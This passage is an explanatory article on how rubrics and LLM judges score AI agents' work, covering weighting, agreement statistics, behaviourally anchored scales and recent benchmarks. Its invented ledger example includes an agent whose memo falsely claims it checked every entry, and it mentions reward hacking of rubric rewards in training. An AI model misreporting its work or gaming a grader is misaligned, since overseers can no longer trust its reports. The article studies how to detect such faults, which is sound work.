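# Rubrics for grading the work of AI agents, and how their design affects scores

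## What a rubric is and how it turns an agent's work into a score

A rubric is a written scoring guide that lists what a grader should judge in a piece of work, describes what earns each score, and gives a rule for combining the judgements into a total. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and researchers and companies now use them to grade the work of AI agents. An agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM) that uses tools, such as a file system, a web browser or a spreadsheet library, to carry out a task over many steps. The grader may be a person or a second LLM, called an LLM judge.

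### The parts of a rubric

A criterion is one aspect of the work that the grader must judge. The levels are the scores available on that criterion, and an anchor is the text or example that defines a level. On a scale from 0 to 4, the anchor for level 3 might read "corrects 9 to 11 of the 12 errors". Many anchors are adjectives such as "good". A behaviourally anchored rating scale (BARS) uses anchors that describe observable acts, which experts have sorted and scaled. A checklist item is a criterion with only two outcomes, met or not met. The combining rule turns these judgements into one number, usually by weighting each criterion.

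Agent benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems) use both graded levels and checklist items. *DuMateBench* (2026), which tests agents on real-world workflows, has three to sixteen weighted criteria in each rubric, with anchored levels from 0 to 4. BankerToolBench, a set of investment-banking tasks, uses only checklist items. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) sampled 24 of its tasks in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* and found between 67 and 128 items per task. *LifeSearch* (2026) uses the word "rubric" differently, to mean a single pass/fail requirement, so its "rubric set" is one rubric in the ordinary sense.

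### From an agent's work to a number

An invented task shows the steps. An agent receives an expense ledger that contains 12 errors, and must correct it and write a one-page memo about the corrections. Output A fixes 11 errors and comes with a terse memo. Output B fixes 4, and its polished memo claims that the agent checked every entry. Output C fixes all 12 but also alters three entries that were correct; suppose its memo is adequate. A simple rubric for the task could look like this:

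| Criterion | Possible judgements | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | Level 0: 0–2 errors; 1: 3–5; 2: 6–8; 3: 9–11; 4: all 12 | up to 6 |
| Memo fits on one page | met / not met | 2 |
| Memo is clear to someone who has not seen the ledger | met / not met | 2 |
| Agent altered a correct entry | found / not found | −3 |

The grader first needs the task, the work and the rubric side by side. The instructions for the LLM judge in *WorkGenesis* (2026), a system that builds practice work for agents, contain the original request, the rubric, the reference files, the deliverable (the product that the agent hands over) and any report from automatic checks. They tell the judge to take one rubric item at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, go further and put each criterion to the model in a separate call, so that a verdict on one criterion is less likely to colour the next.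 Once the verdicts are in, the rest is arithmetic. The usual rule is a normalised weighted sum, points earned divided by points available:

score = sum of (weight × value) over all criteria ÷ sum of the positive weights

The value is 1 for a criterion met, 0 for one not met, and a fraction for a level in between, so level 3 out of 4 counts as 0.75. A fault with a negative weight subtracts points when the grader finds it, but does not add to the points available. In the version that Rao and Callison-Burch use, a total below 0 becomes 0. For the three ledgers the sums come out as follows:

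| Output | Errors corrected | One page | Clear memo | Altered entries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 / 10 = 0.65 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5.5 / 10 = 0.55 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 2 | −3 | 7 / 10 = 0.70 |

Output C ranks first, although its ledger still has three wrong entries and A's has one. The graders made no mistakes; the ranking results from the 3-point penalty. With a 4-point penalty, C would fall between A and B, and with a 6-point penalty it would finish last. The positive weights affect the ranking just as much. If the first three criteria had equal weights, B would beat A by 0.75 to 0.58, even with eight errors still in its ledger.

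Rubrics also differ in how they count faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rule that treats each avoided fault as points earned and adds the size of the penalties to the points available. An agent that returned the ledger untouched and wrote no memo would score 3 out of 13, or 0.23, under that rule because it damaged nothing, but zero under the first rule. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) builds the penalty into the criterion. On some of its dimensions, a partly met criterion earns half its points, an omission earns nothing, and an error subtracts half. One response met one of seven criteria, partly met three and missed three, so it earned 2.5/7 of the points, or 35.71 out of 100.

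### Why agents' work needs rubrics at all

A program can grade some tasks. It can run a test suite on an agent's code or compare a short answer with a stored one. Early agent benchmarks kept to such tasks, and Dücker and colleagues point out that this limited the benchmarks' scope and realism. The banking tasks they study take a junior banker five hours on average and end in several files, such as a spreadsheet model and a slide deck. A good deck can take many forms, and no stored answer will match all of them.

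*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the ledger. A user asks for a column of totals in one sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets left alone. One agent writes formulas, while another computes the same numbers and pastes them in as constants, which won't update when someone edits the sheet. Both results pass a comparison of values, and both pass a plausible three-item rubric that doesn't mention whether the totals should update. A rubric can be used to judge such a property only if its author has noticed that the property matters.

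A grader can also combine a rubric with a program. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) uses 129 yes/no criteria to grade spreadsheets that agents build from scratch. Fixed rules decide 20 of them, including whether the final figures are right. An LLM judge decides the other 109, such as whether the row labels are clear, because acceptable layouts differ too much for a rule. Similarly, a short script with an answer key could count the corrected and damaged entries in the ledger more dependably than any reader, but it could not grade the memo.

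### HealthBench, a rubric benchmark at scale

HealthBench (Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) is probably the best-known large example, though it grades chatbot replies to health questions, not files that an agent produces. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, close to ten for each. The criteria are specific to each conversation, so HealthBench has no general scale for "medical quality".

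Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two examples. A reply earns 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin (a blood thinner) after a missed dose. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets. As with the ledger, the score is the sum of the points on those criteria divided by the maximum possible. About 30% of the criteria in the set that Agnoli and colleagues used described content to avoid.

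The AI summaries that Google shows above its search results earned 38.2% of the available points when graded with the rubrics. The scores for individual criteria are more informative than this total. The summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of the points for completeness, so the total was low mostly because they left out information.

### What people do with the scores

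People use rubric scores to rank systems, decide whether work is acceptable, and train models. The requirements for a grader differ among these uses.

Taking ten points off every response doesn't change their ranking, but it can turn a pass into a failure if work must reach a cut-off score to count as good enough. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 configurations of LLM judges with workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. The workers used a nine-point scale on which 7 meant just usable without edits. Every configuration ordered the responses better than chance, but the share of responses judged acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9% across configurations, compared with 61.1% for the workers.

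A cut-off can apply to individual criteria or groups of criteria instead of the total score. Poeltl and colleagues pass a spreadsheet only if all its final figures are right and it breaks no more than a few criteria at each of four levels of importance. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks. Their weighted scores are much higher, with one strong agent averaging about 90 out of 100. But an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would generally get around 50, because many criteria concern structure and format that the input already has. A score of 50 therefore represents almost no work.

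In training, the score becomes a reward. The model produces many attempts, a judge scores them against the rubric, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early example, sorted criteria into essential, important, optional and "pitfall" (a common mistake). Training demands more of a rubric than the other uses do, because a model can learn anything that raises the score, whether or not it improves the work.

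### Measuring how well a grader agrees with a reference

Researchers check how good a grader is by comparing its scores with reference scores, usually from experts. Several statistics summarise the comparison, and they can disagree sharply. For example, suppose graders score six outputs (A, B, C and three more) on the "errors corrected" criterion, which has levels from 0 to 4. The severe grader scores every output one level too low, and the mid-scale grader avoids the ends of the scale.

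| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Severe grader | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Mid-scale grader | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

| | Correlation | Cohen's kappa | Weighted kappa | Mean bias | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe grader | 1.00 | −0.16 | 0.76 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mid-scale grader | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.0 | 0.40 |

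Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson correlation (in the table) uses the scores themselves, while Spearman correlation uses only their ranks. Neither changes if a grader shifts every score by the same amount, so the severe grader has a correlation of 1.00 even though none of its scores are correct. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) states that correlations do not establish agreement.

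Cohen's kappa measures exact agreement between two graders, corrected for chance. If p is the share of cases in which they give the same level, and e is the share in which they would match by chance given how often each uses each level, then kappa is (p − e) / (1 − e). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two bankers who graded BankerToolBench items for Dücker and colleagues agreed on 92.1% of them, and the kappa was 0.82. Kappa is lower than the raw agreement because about two-thirds of the items were met, and two people marking items as met at random at that rate would agree about 55% of the time.

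Ordinary kappa counts a miss by one level the same as a miss by four. Quadratically weighted kappa weights each miss by the square of its size. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) writes it as 1 − ΣwO / ΣwE, where O is the observed share of each pair of scores, E is the share expected by chance, and w is the squared distance between the two scores, scaled so that the largest possible miss counts as 1. The paper, which studies school assessment, treats values above 0.70 as substantial agreement. The severe grader reaches 0.76 without getting any score right, which is higher than the value for the mid-scale grader, which got two of six exactly right.

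Both forms of kappa can also be low when graders agree on most items, if nearly all the scores are the same. If two graders each mark 95 of 100 items as met and have no failed items in common, they agree on 90 items, but kappa is slightly below zero. For this reason, *Exposía* (2026), a study of student research proposals, reports weighted agreement without the chance correction.

Mean bias is the average of the grader's score minus the reference score. It is negative when the grader is severe and positive when the grader is lenient. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the grader's scores (how far they typically lie from their mean) divided by that of the reference scores. A ratio well under 1 means that the grader gives similar scores to work of unequal quality. A grader can have zero bias and still score individual pieces of work wrongly, as the mid-scale grader does when its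 overestimates of B and D cancel its underestimates of C and F. If level 4 were the cut-off, C and F would pass on the reference scores, but neither grader would pass anything.

Lyu and Thompson found a case of this. One judge, built on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, had a mean bias of only +0.12 on the nine-point scale. But its spread ratio was 0.83, which bunched its scores near the cut-off, and it accepted 17.3 percentage points more of the responses than the workers did. Because a single statistic can miss such differences, it seems sensible to ask for at least a correlation, a bias and a spread ratio, plus the share of work accepted wherever there is a cut-off. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports rank correlation, weighted kappa and signed bias together.

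### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if the same grader gives it again on a second run, or another grader gives it using the same rubric, and valid if it is correct. The statistics above measure reliability when they compare a grader's scores with its own earlier ones, and provide evidence about validity when they compare them with a trustworthy reference.

The direct test of a judge's reliability is to have it grade the same work more than once. Poeltl and colleagues had their LLM judge grade 90 spreadsheets three times each, and 90.0% of its verdicts on individual criteria were the same in all three runs. When they used a stronger model as the judge, its scores correlated at 0.901 with the first judge's but averaged 1.91 points lower out of 100.

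The human judgements used to check an automated grader are themselves inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician judgements on 34 criteria that many HealthBench conversations share. The physicians disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. Little of this came from some physicians being harsher than others. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, the choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the rest was tied to the particular case. Agnoli and colleagues checked a sample of 3,000 graded examples and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681 on macro-F1, an index that runs from 0 to 1).

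A grader can give the same score every time and still be wrong. One that read only the memos would give output B a high mark on every run. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven LLM judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. When an edit changed only the wording, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time, so a test of consistency alone would have rated them highly. But when a small edit changed the correct verdict, they changed theirs only 31.9% of the time.

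Agreement among several judges does not rule this out either. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that aimed to count the falsehoods asserted by agents working in teams. The original judge counted any statement that contradicted the facts, including sentences in which one agent reported a teammate's mistake. Labels from three capable judges reproduced the same miscount under the same scoring, because the question they were given was flawed.

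Evidence that a grader is valid has to come from outside the grader. Poeltl and colleagues had experts grade 12 of the agents' spreadsheets and compared 1,152 verdicts with the judge's. The judge was right on 96.4% of them. It wrongly flagged 1.82% of the criteria that the work satisfied and missed 11.1% of the real violations. Its errors therefore tend to favour the agents, and the 16% pass rate is best read as an upper bound.

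## Behaviourally anchored rating scales: how they are built and how well they work

When one author writes all the anchors in a rubric, differences in how people read them show up only after graders have used them. In 1963 the psychologists P. C. Smith and L. M. Kendall published a procedure for finding these differences before grading starts, in which several groups of people collect, sort and rate candidate anchors. They called the result a behavioural expectation scale, but it is now usually called a behaviourally anchored rating scale (BARS). Nearly all the evidence on these scales comes from managers rating employees or students rating people on videotape, so it applies to agents' work only by analogy.

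### Smith and Kendall's procedure

First, a group of people who know the job well names and defines the criteria, which industrial psychologists call dimensions. A group is less likely than a single author to forget something important or to pick criteria because they are easy to count. Factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together, can also help. *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents* (Sprecher, 1965) used it to split a general rating of engineers into separate components.

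The experts then collect critical incidents, which are short descriptions of notably effective or ineffective things a worker did. This ties the anchors to acts that a grader can observe, such as a clerk ringing the supplier about a missing invoice, rather than to traits the grader must infer, such as conscientiousness. The technique is older than BARS and takes a lot of work. According to the National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), one project on military officers gathered more than 3,000 incidents. Measurement experts also worry that a collection can miss important behaviours, and that loosely worded incidents don't show clearly how good the performance was. Since observers report exceptionally good and bad acts, there may also be few incidents for the middle of the scale.

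In the third step, a second group, who did not write the incidents, receives the definitions of the criteria and the incidents in shuffled order, and puts each incident under the criterion it seems to illustrate. Smith and Kendall called this "retranslation", by analogy with translating a text back into its original language to check whether the meaning survived. The developers drop any incident that the group does not place under its original criterion. Sorting identifies both ambiguous incidents and overlapping criteria. If the incidents for "initiative" are often placed under "effort", graders probably won't be able to tell the two apart either.

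A panel next rates how good or bad each surviving incident is on a numbered scale. The developers place each incident at its mean rating, so its position no longer depends on one author's standards. Finally, they keep only the incidents on which the panel's ratings were close together, and choose a set whose means cover the scale. They check for agreement because the mean can hide disagreement. If half the panel rates an incident 1 and the other half rates it 7, the mean is 4, and a grader who agrees with either half will be puzzled to find the incident at level 4.

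Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, describes the finished scales as usually having five to ten criteria, often one to a page. Each criterion has a general description and a series of anchors ranging from excellent to poor. The grader picks the level that best describes the person's performance. The anchors are examples, so the person need not have done exactly what an anchor describes. The grader considers whether such behaviour would be expected from that person, which is why the original name included the word "expectation".

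Two reports from ETS, the American testing organisation, show how much work it takes to build these scales. *Development of the Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, by Klieger, Kell and colleagues, describes scales for jobs that need vocational training or an associate's degree. The researchers took seven criteria mainly from earlier research. Managers then supplied about 430 incidents, which the researchers turned into behavioural statements. A different group of managers confirmed that the statements were relevant to their staff, sorted the statements back into the criteria and rated how effective each behaviour was. The final scales have six points each, 42 in all, so the project collected about ten incidents per point.

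Some levels still had gaps, so Klieger and colleagues modified statements to fill them. Assessment experts then confirmed that the final statements were adequate. This seems a reasonable compromise, but expert approval is a weaker check than sorting and rating the statements again, because a small change of wording can move a statement up or down the scale.

Incidents can come from cheaper sources than experienced managers. Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, wrote 12 job-interview questions about four social skills and put them to 68 people on an online crowdsourcing platform. The researchers used the answers as incidents and judged them good enough to build scales from. That does not show whether the finished scales grade interviews as well as scales built from experts' incidents.

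### A scale for the ledger task

Under the simple rubric for the expense ledger, Output B's memo got full marks for length and clarity, even though the agent fixed only 4 of the 12 errors and wrote in the memo that it had checked every entry. A new criterion, "accuracy of the reported work", could cover this gap by measuring how closely the memo's account of the agent's work matches the ledger and the trace (the record of the agent's steps).

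Suppose that six bookkeepers who have reviewed such ledgers write the incidents. Eight other bookkeepers sort them among four criteria: errors corrected, damage to correct entries, clarity of the memo, and accuracy of the reported work. The same eight then rate the survivors from 0 to 4. The developers decide beforehand to keep an incident only if at least six of the eight sort it into the intended criterion and the standard deviation of the ratings is no more than 0.75. Here are seven of the invented incidents:

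| Incident | Sorted into this criterion | Mean level | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The memo lists every changed entry with its old and new amounts, and names an error that the agent could not resolve. | 8 of 8 | 3.9 | 0.33 | Anchor for 4 |
| The memo describes every change correctly but gives the wrong entry number for one. | 7 of 8 | 3.0 | 0.50 | Anchor for 3 |
| Everything in the memo is true, but it leaves out two entries that the agent changed. | 8 of 8 | 1.8 | 0.43 | Anchor for 2 |
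| The memo reports three corrections that the agent did not make. | 8 of 8 | 1.0 | 0.50 | Anchor for 1 |
| The memo claims that the agent checked every entry. The trace shows that it opened fewer than half, and eight errors remain. | 7 of 8 | 0.1 | 0.33 | Anchor for 0 |
| The memo describes the changes as "various adjustments" and gives no entry numbers. | 4 of 8 | – | – | Rejected in sorting |
| The memo claims that the agent compared the totals with the bank statement. The trace shows no comparison, but the totals are right. | 8 of 8 | 1.6 | 1.41 | Rejected for disagreement about level |

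The "various adjustments" memo failed because four bookkeepers thought it concealed what the agent had done, and the other four thought it was just badly written. Using it as an anchor would encourage graders to take marks off under two criteria for one fault.

All eight bookkeepers assigned the bank-statement memo to the same criterion, but they disagreed on how bad it was. Three rated it 0, one rated it 1, and four rated it 3. The mean rounds to level 2, which nobody chose. The bookkeepers disagree about the criterion itself, so better wording would not help much. Some think inventing a check is serious whether or not it did any harm, and others see it as a minor slip in an otherwise correct account. The developers have to settle that question in the criterion's definition before they can use incidents of this kind.

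A scale of adjectives for the same criterion might run from "poor" through "fair", "adequate" and "good" to "excellent". It is quick to write, but graders can reasonably disagree about how to apply it. One might call the memo that leaves out two changes "good" because every sentence is true, while another might call it "fair" because the ledger's owner won't know about two altered entries. The behavioural scale describes this omission at level 2, where both graders can find it. Output B would score 0 on that scale, however polished its memo.

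A memo can match more than one level of the behavioural scale. It might give old and new amounts for every change it mentions, as at level 4, but leave out two changes, as at level 2. The grader then has to decide which resemblance matters more. The anchors also fit only this sort of task, so a team that wanted to grade slide decks would need new incidents and probably new bookkeepers.

### Does the format improve ratings?

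Workplace studies have produced mixed results. In *A fairer examination of rating scales when used for performance appraisal* (Tziner, 1984), 57 managers at an aircraft plant, all with some training in rating, appraised 376 subordinates on both a BARS form and an ordinary graphic scale. The BARS ratings showed less leniency and less halo (where a rater's overall impression determines the separate scores). Raters also agreed more closely when they used BARS.

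Borman and Dunnette (1975), in *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings*, tested the effect of the anchors more directly. They had 23 US Navy officers rate subordinates on three forms: one with behavioural anchors, one with the same criteria and definitions but no anchors, and one with personality traits. The anchored form was "somewhat superior" on three of four measures, a modest result given so few raters.

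The best-known unfavourable result comes from Borman and Vallon (1974), *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed*. Pairs of supervisors at two large hospitals rated 24 groups of nurses using both Smith and Kendall's behavioural scale and a simpler one with numbered levels. With the behavioural scale, raters agreed slightly more and were slightly more confident. With the simpler scale, they were significantly less lenient and distinguished better among the nurses. Borman and Vallon suggested that the behavioural scale suffered from having been developed elsewhere, since the supervisors had taken no part in building it and some of its anchors may not have suited their hospitals.

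If that explanation is right, people may benefit from building a BARS as well as from reading it. Supervisors who have spent hours arguing about incidents already share a standard, and would probably rate more consistently on any form. People who download a scale and use it unchanged would miss this benefit.

Pulakos cites reviews of the wider literature by Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis (1975) and by Landy and Farr (1980) as part of the evidence that changing the rating format had not been a particularly useful way to improve ratings. Landy and Farr proposed a moratorium on format research, and few such studies followed. Psychologists turned to studying how raters take in and remember information about employees.

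There were already reasons to be cautious about that verdict. *Behavioral expectation scales versus nonanchored and trait rating systems*, a study of sales staff, points out that students rated their lecturers in many of the comparisons, and that managers rated their staff in only a few sound ones. A more basic objection concerns how the studies measured success.

### Rating errors and accuracy

Most of the older studies had no correct scores to compare the ratings with, so researchers counted "rating errors" such as leniency and halo, and assumed that a scale with fewer of them was more accurate. This assumption can easily be wrong. If most of a team does good work, a form that lowers the average score will appear less lenient but be less accurate. If people who plan well also tend to write well, a form that makes those two scores less similar will appear to have less halo but be less accurate.

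Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, object to the reviews by citing research in which rating errors were only weakly related to accuracy. The relation was sometimes positive, so that ratings with more "error" were more accurate. Pulakos similarly notes that training raters to avoid the usual errors reduced those errors but had virtually no effect on accuracy.

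The objection applies to both sides. Tziner's favourable result is based largely on leniency and halo, and the results against BARS from the two hospitals are based on leniency and on how far the ratings distinguished between the nurses. Agreement between raters doesn't show that ratings are accurate either. The older comparisons therefore seem to leave open whether BARS work better than other scales, and the reviewers reached a conclusion too soon.

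In two studies, Hoffman and colleagues used forms that define each criterion and give examples of effective and ineffective behaviour. These forms are not BARS as such, since they do not tie any example to a scale point. This design was a response to known complaints about BARS. Raters struggle to match very specific anchors to what they have seen, or find that two anchors fit the same person, as with the ledger memo above. Some also treat the anchors as the only acts that count. Murphy and Constans (1987), in *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, had found that unrepresentative anchors could bias ratings towards those anchors.

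In the field study, supervisors and subordinates rated 321 managers who were taking an executive MBA course. In 2004 and 2005, the raters of 131 managers used a standard form. From 2006 to 2008, the raters of the other 190 used a form with the added definitions and examples. Hoffman and colleagues compared the forms on the seven criteria (25 items) that appeared on both.

Nobody knew the managers' true performance, so the researchers used a statistical model to divide the variation in scores into three parts: the criteria, who was rating (supervisor or subordinates), and error. The share due to the criteria rose from 19% on the standard form to 31% on the new one, while error fell from 50% to 40% and the share due to who was rating barely changed. The average correlation between criteria fell from 0.58 to 0.40. The new form seems to have helped raters judge the criteria separately, though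 this doesn't prove that their scores were more accurate. The differences may also have other causes, since different cohorts used the two forms and the new form had changed in other ways.

In the laboratory study, Hoffman and colleagues randomly assigned 151 students to three groups, and each student watched two videotaped meetings between a manager and a subordinate. The study could measure accuracy directly because three trained experts had already agreed on reference scores for the managers on five criteria. All the students had definitions and a checklist of behaviours. One group also had examples of effective and ineffective behaviour on the form. Another had no examples but received frame-of-reference training, in which raters discuss what each level looks like, practise on a sample, and learn what score it should have received.

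| Measure | Control | Examples on the form | Frame-of-reference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the overall average score (lower is better) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Error in separating the two managers overall (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Error in each manager's pattern of strengths and weaknesses (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Index of correlation with the experts' scores (higher is better; can exceed 1) | 0.62 | 1.03 | 0.92 |

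Taken together, the accuracy measures showed that ratings were more accurate with the examples than with the control form. The overall effect was about the same size as that of training (partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, was 0.18 and 0.19). This is fairly good evidence that behavioural examples help, because they were the only difference between the two forms. However, the examples did not significantly help raters separate the two managers overall, but training did. Someone ranking systems would want this kind of accuracy most. Hoffman and colleagues describe the effects across the two studies as generally small to moderate.

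Their results support showing graders concrete behaviour, but they don't show that sorting and scaling the incidents adds anything, because the new forms didn't assign an example to each level. For an organisation with limited time, definitions and a few good examples may provide much of the benefit.

Training also has to suit the scale. Pulakos assigned 144 students to six groups, one for each combination of two rating formats and three kinds of preparation. One format was a BARS with seven anchors for each of five criteria. The other was a behavioural observation scale, on which raters report how often a manager did certain things. The preparation was frame-of-reference training, training in noticing and counting behaviours, or an unrelated role-play exercise. All the students then rated six videotaped managers.

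Students using BARS were most accurate after frame-of-reference training, less accurate after training in counting, and least accurate after the role play. With the observation scale, only training in counting helped. Pulakos did not set out to show which format is better, but the results suggest that graders need to practise the task their scale requires, whether that is choosing a level or spotting particular acts. Graded examples in an LLM judge's instructions can provide something similar, but the benefit seen in students may not carry over.

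The National Research Council describes research suggesting that supervisors remember employees by general traits, such as maturity or initiative. When a BARS form lists specific behaviours, the supervisor may reconstruct them from that general impression instead of recalling what happened. This problem matters less for agents' work, because a grader who has the ledger, memo and trace open doesn't have to rely on memory.

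### Anchors for LLM judges

*Trace2Eval*, a benchmark of 129 coding tasks reconstructed from real users' sessions, is a recent attempt to test anchors before giving them to a model. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) began with the reasons people had given for preferring one piece of agent-written code over another. Missing functionality came up in 58.5% of these reasons, and whether the code would run in 33.8%. Experts then settled on 11 criteria and drafted anchors for scores of 0, 1 and 2.

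Two annotators with software experience then scored the same deliverables independently and wrote down their reasons. Shi and colleagues compared the scores and reasons, rewrote anchors that the annotators had read differently, and repeated the process until they considered agreement high. A third annotator reviewed the deliverables and the earlier scores and reasons, then set the reference scores.

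When the LLM judge used the anchors that worked for people, its scores did not match the reference scores closely enough. So Shi and colleagues revised the judge's anchors over several more rounds, without changing the criteria, weights or reference scores. They specified what evidence to inspect, how serious a defect must be to lower the score, and which criterion each defect belongs to. They argue that an experienced developer can fill in a broad anchor from professional knowledge, but the judge needs the boundary cases spelled out.

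Shi and colleagues' method shares the main idea of Smith and Kendall's procedure, that disagreement between people is evidence of a bad anchor. But Shi and colleagues tested whole anchors in use, and did not have a separate group sort incidents into criteria or rate their level. Testing in use covers everything a grader has to do, but the anchors may come to suit two particular annotators and one batch of work.

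Final agreement on the 56 deliverables was low. Cohen's kappa, averaged over the criteria by weight, was 0.34 between the two annotators and 0.17 between the judge and the reference. Some of the low values probably arise because most deliverables received the same score, which depresses kappa. For readability, kappa between the annotators was 0.00, although their scores were never more than one level from the reference. This is a weaker explanation for the judge's kappa of 0.29 with the reference on whether the code runs, because the annotators reached 0.62 with each other on that criterion. The judge did much better at separating a score of 0 from anything higher, matching the reference 93.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the annotators.

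Shi and colleagues also tested whether the rubric gave useful feedback. When agents used the feedback to revise their work, scores rose by an average of 10.05 percentage points across 19 combinations of model and agent software, more than when agents tried again without feedback. In one case, an agent replaced a placeholder with working pages and forms, and a browser test confirmed the repair. However, the same judge used the same rubric to score the work before and after revision, so the average gain is stronger evidence that agents can follow the feedback than that the scores are accurate.

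A scale with "BARS" in its name was not necessarily built using the procedure for behaviourally anchored rating scales. T-BARS, from *coTherapist* (Adhikary, Rawat and Chakraborty, 2026), stands for "Therapist Behavior Rating Scale". An LLM judge uses it to score a small language model's replies to mental-health professionals on 20 skills, such as reflective listening and risk awareness. All 20 skills share the same five level descriptions, including "Adequate but mechanical or incomplete" for level 2 and "Good, contextually appropriate" for level 3.

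These are adjectives, and they don't define the difference between a level 2 and a level 3 in risk awareness. Adhikary and colleagues drew the skills from the literature on counselling and clinical supervision, but don't describe collecting, sorting or scaling incidents. The judge must cite evidence from the reply before giving a score, which may help. Still, their model's average of 3.2, against 3.5 for humans, comes from a general quality scale and lacks the support a BARS would give it.

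*A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original idea. Its scales grade what surgeons say to trainees during operations. In each of five separate runs, GPT-4o was given 50 real remarks and proposed criteria, with anchors for levels 1, 3 and 5 of a five-point scale. The researchers then applied all the criteria to the full set of remarks and merged those whose scores rose and fell together. Six criteria remained, including urgency, clarity and encouragement.

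Merging guards against overlapping criteria, as retranslation does. But nobody sorted the anchors back into criteria or rated what level each one represented, and levels 2 and 4 have no anchors. Kocielnik and colleagues instead checked the finished scales by having two people with domain knowledge score 30 remarks after a training session. The weighted kappa between the two raters ranged from 0.44 for timeliness to 0.79 for encouragement, and GPT-4o's agreement with their average ranged from 0.54 to 0.79. With only 30 remarks, these figures have wide margins of error.

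The scales also had to predict an outcome outside the ratings, which Smith and Kendall's steps do not require. Kocielnik and colleagues used the six scores to predict which of 4,210 remarks led the trainee to change what they were doing. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores reached 0.75, compared with 0.70 for categories that human experts defined and applied by hand. Higher scores did not always go with more change, however. Trainees adjusted less often after encouraging remarks, probably because praise usually means "carry on". The result therefore shows that the scores help predict these changes, but not that a higher score on every criterion means better teaching.

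Two other models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-Next, predicted trainees' reactions almost as well with the same anchors. Their individual scores agreed with GPT-4o's only moderately, with average kappas of 0.53 and 0.60. Agreement was lower for encouragement and timeliness than for urgency and actionability. Changing the judge model may resemble moving to a new hospital in Borman and Vallon's study, where raters used the same anchors but had not built them. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend rechecking the scores against human raters whenever the judge model changes.

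## Yes/no checklists, graded levels and overall scores

Rubric authors need anchors only for criteria that have levels. They can instead break the work down into many yes/no items or have the grader give one overall score. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues call an overall score "holistic", a set of separately graded criteria "analytic" and a list of yes/no items "atomic". The grader decides whether the work has a property when using atomic items, and how much of the property it has when using graded criteria.

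Detailed criteria take a lot of work to write. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 101 tasks for agents that write research reports. Each task has 20 to 43 criteria, and people spent more than 2,800 hours building the benchmark, or about an hour per criterion. An overall score needs almost no preparation, but it leaves far more for the grader to decide.

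### The ledger under each form

In the expense-ledger task, A fixed 11 of the 12 errors, B fixed 4, and C fixed all 12 but damaged 3 correct entries.

Suppose the checklist has 14 items: one for each error corrected, one for a memo that fits on a page and one for a clear memo. The graded rubric has two criteria, the ledger and the memo, each with levels from 0 to 4. A finished ledger with no wrong entries gets level 4, one or two wrong entries get level 3, three to five get level 2, and six to eight get level 1. The memo's level depends only on how well it is written, so A's terse memo gets 2, B's polished one 4 and C's adequate one 3.

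| Form | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist of 14 required contents | 12/14 | 6/14 | 14/14 |
| Two graded criteria, equal weights | 5/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Two graded criteria, ledger counts double | 8/12 | 6/12 | 7/12 |

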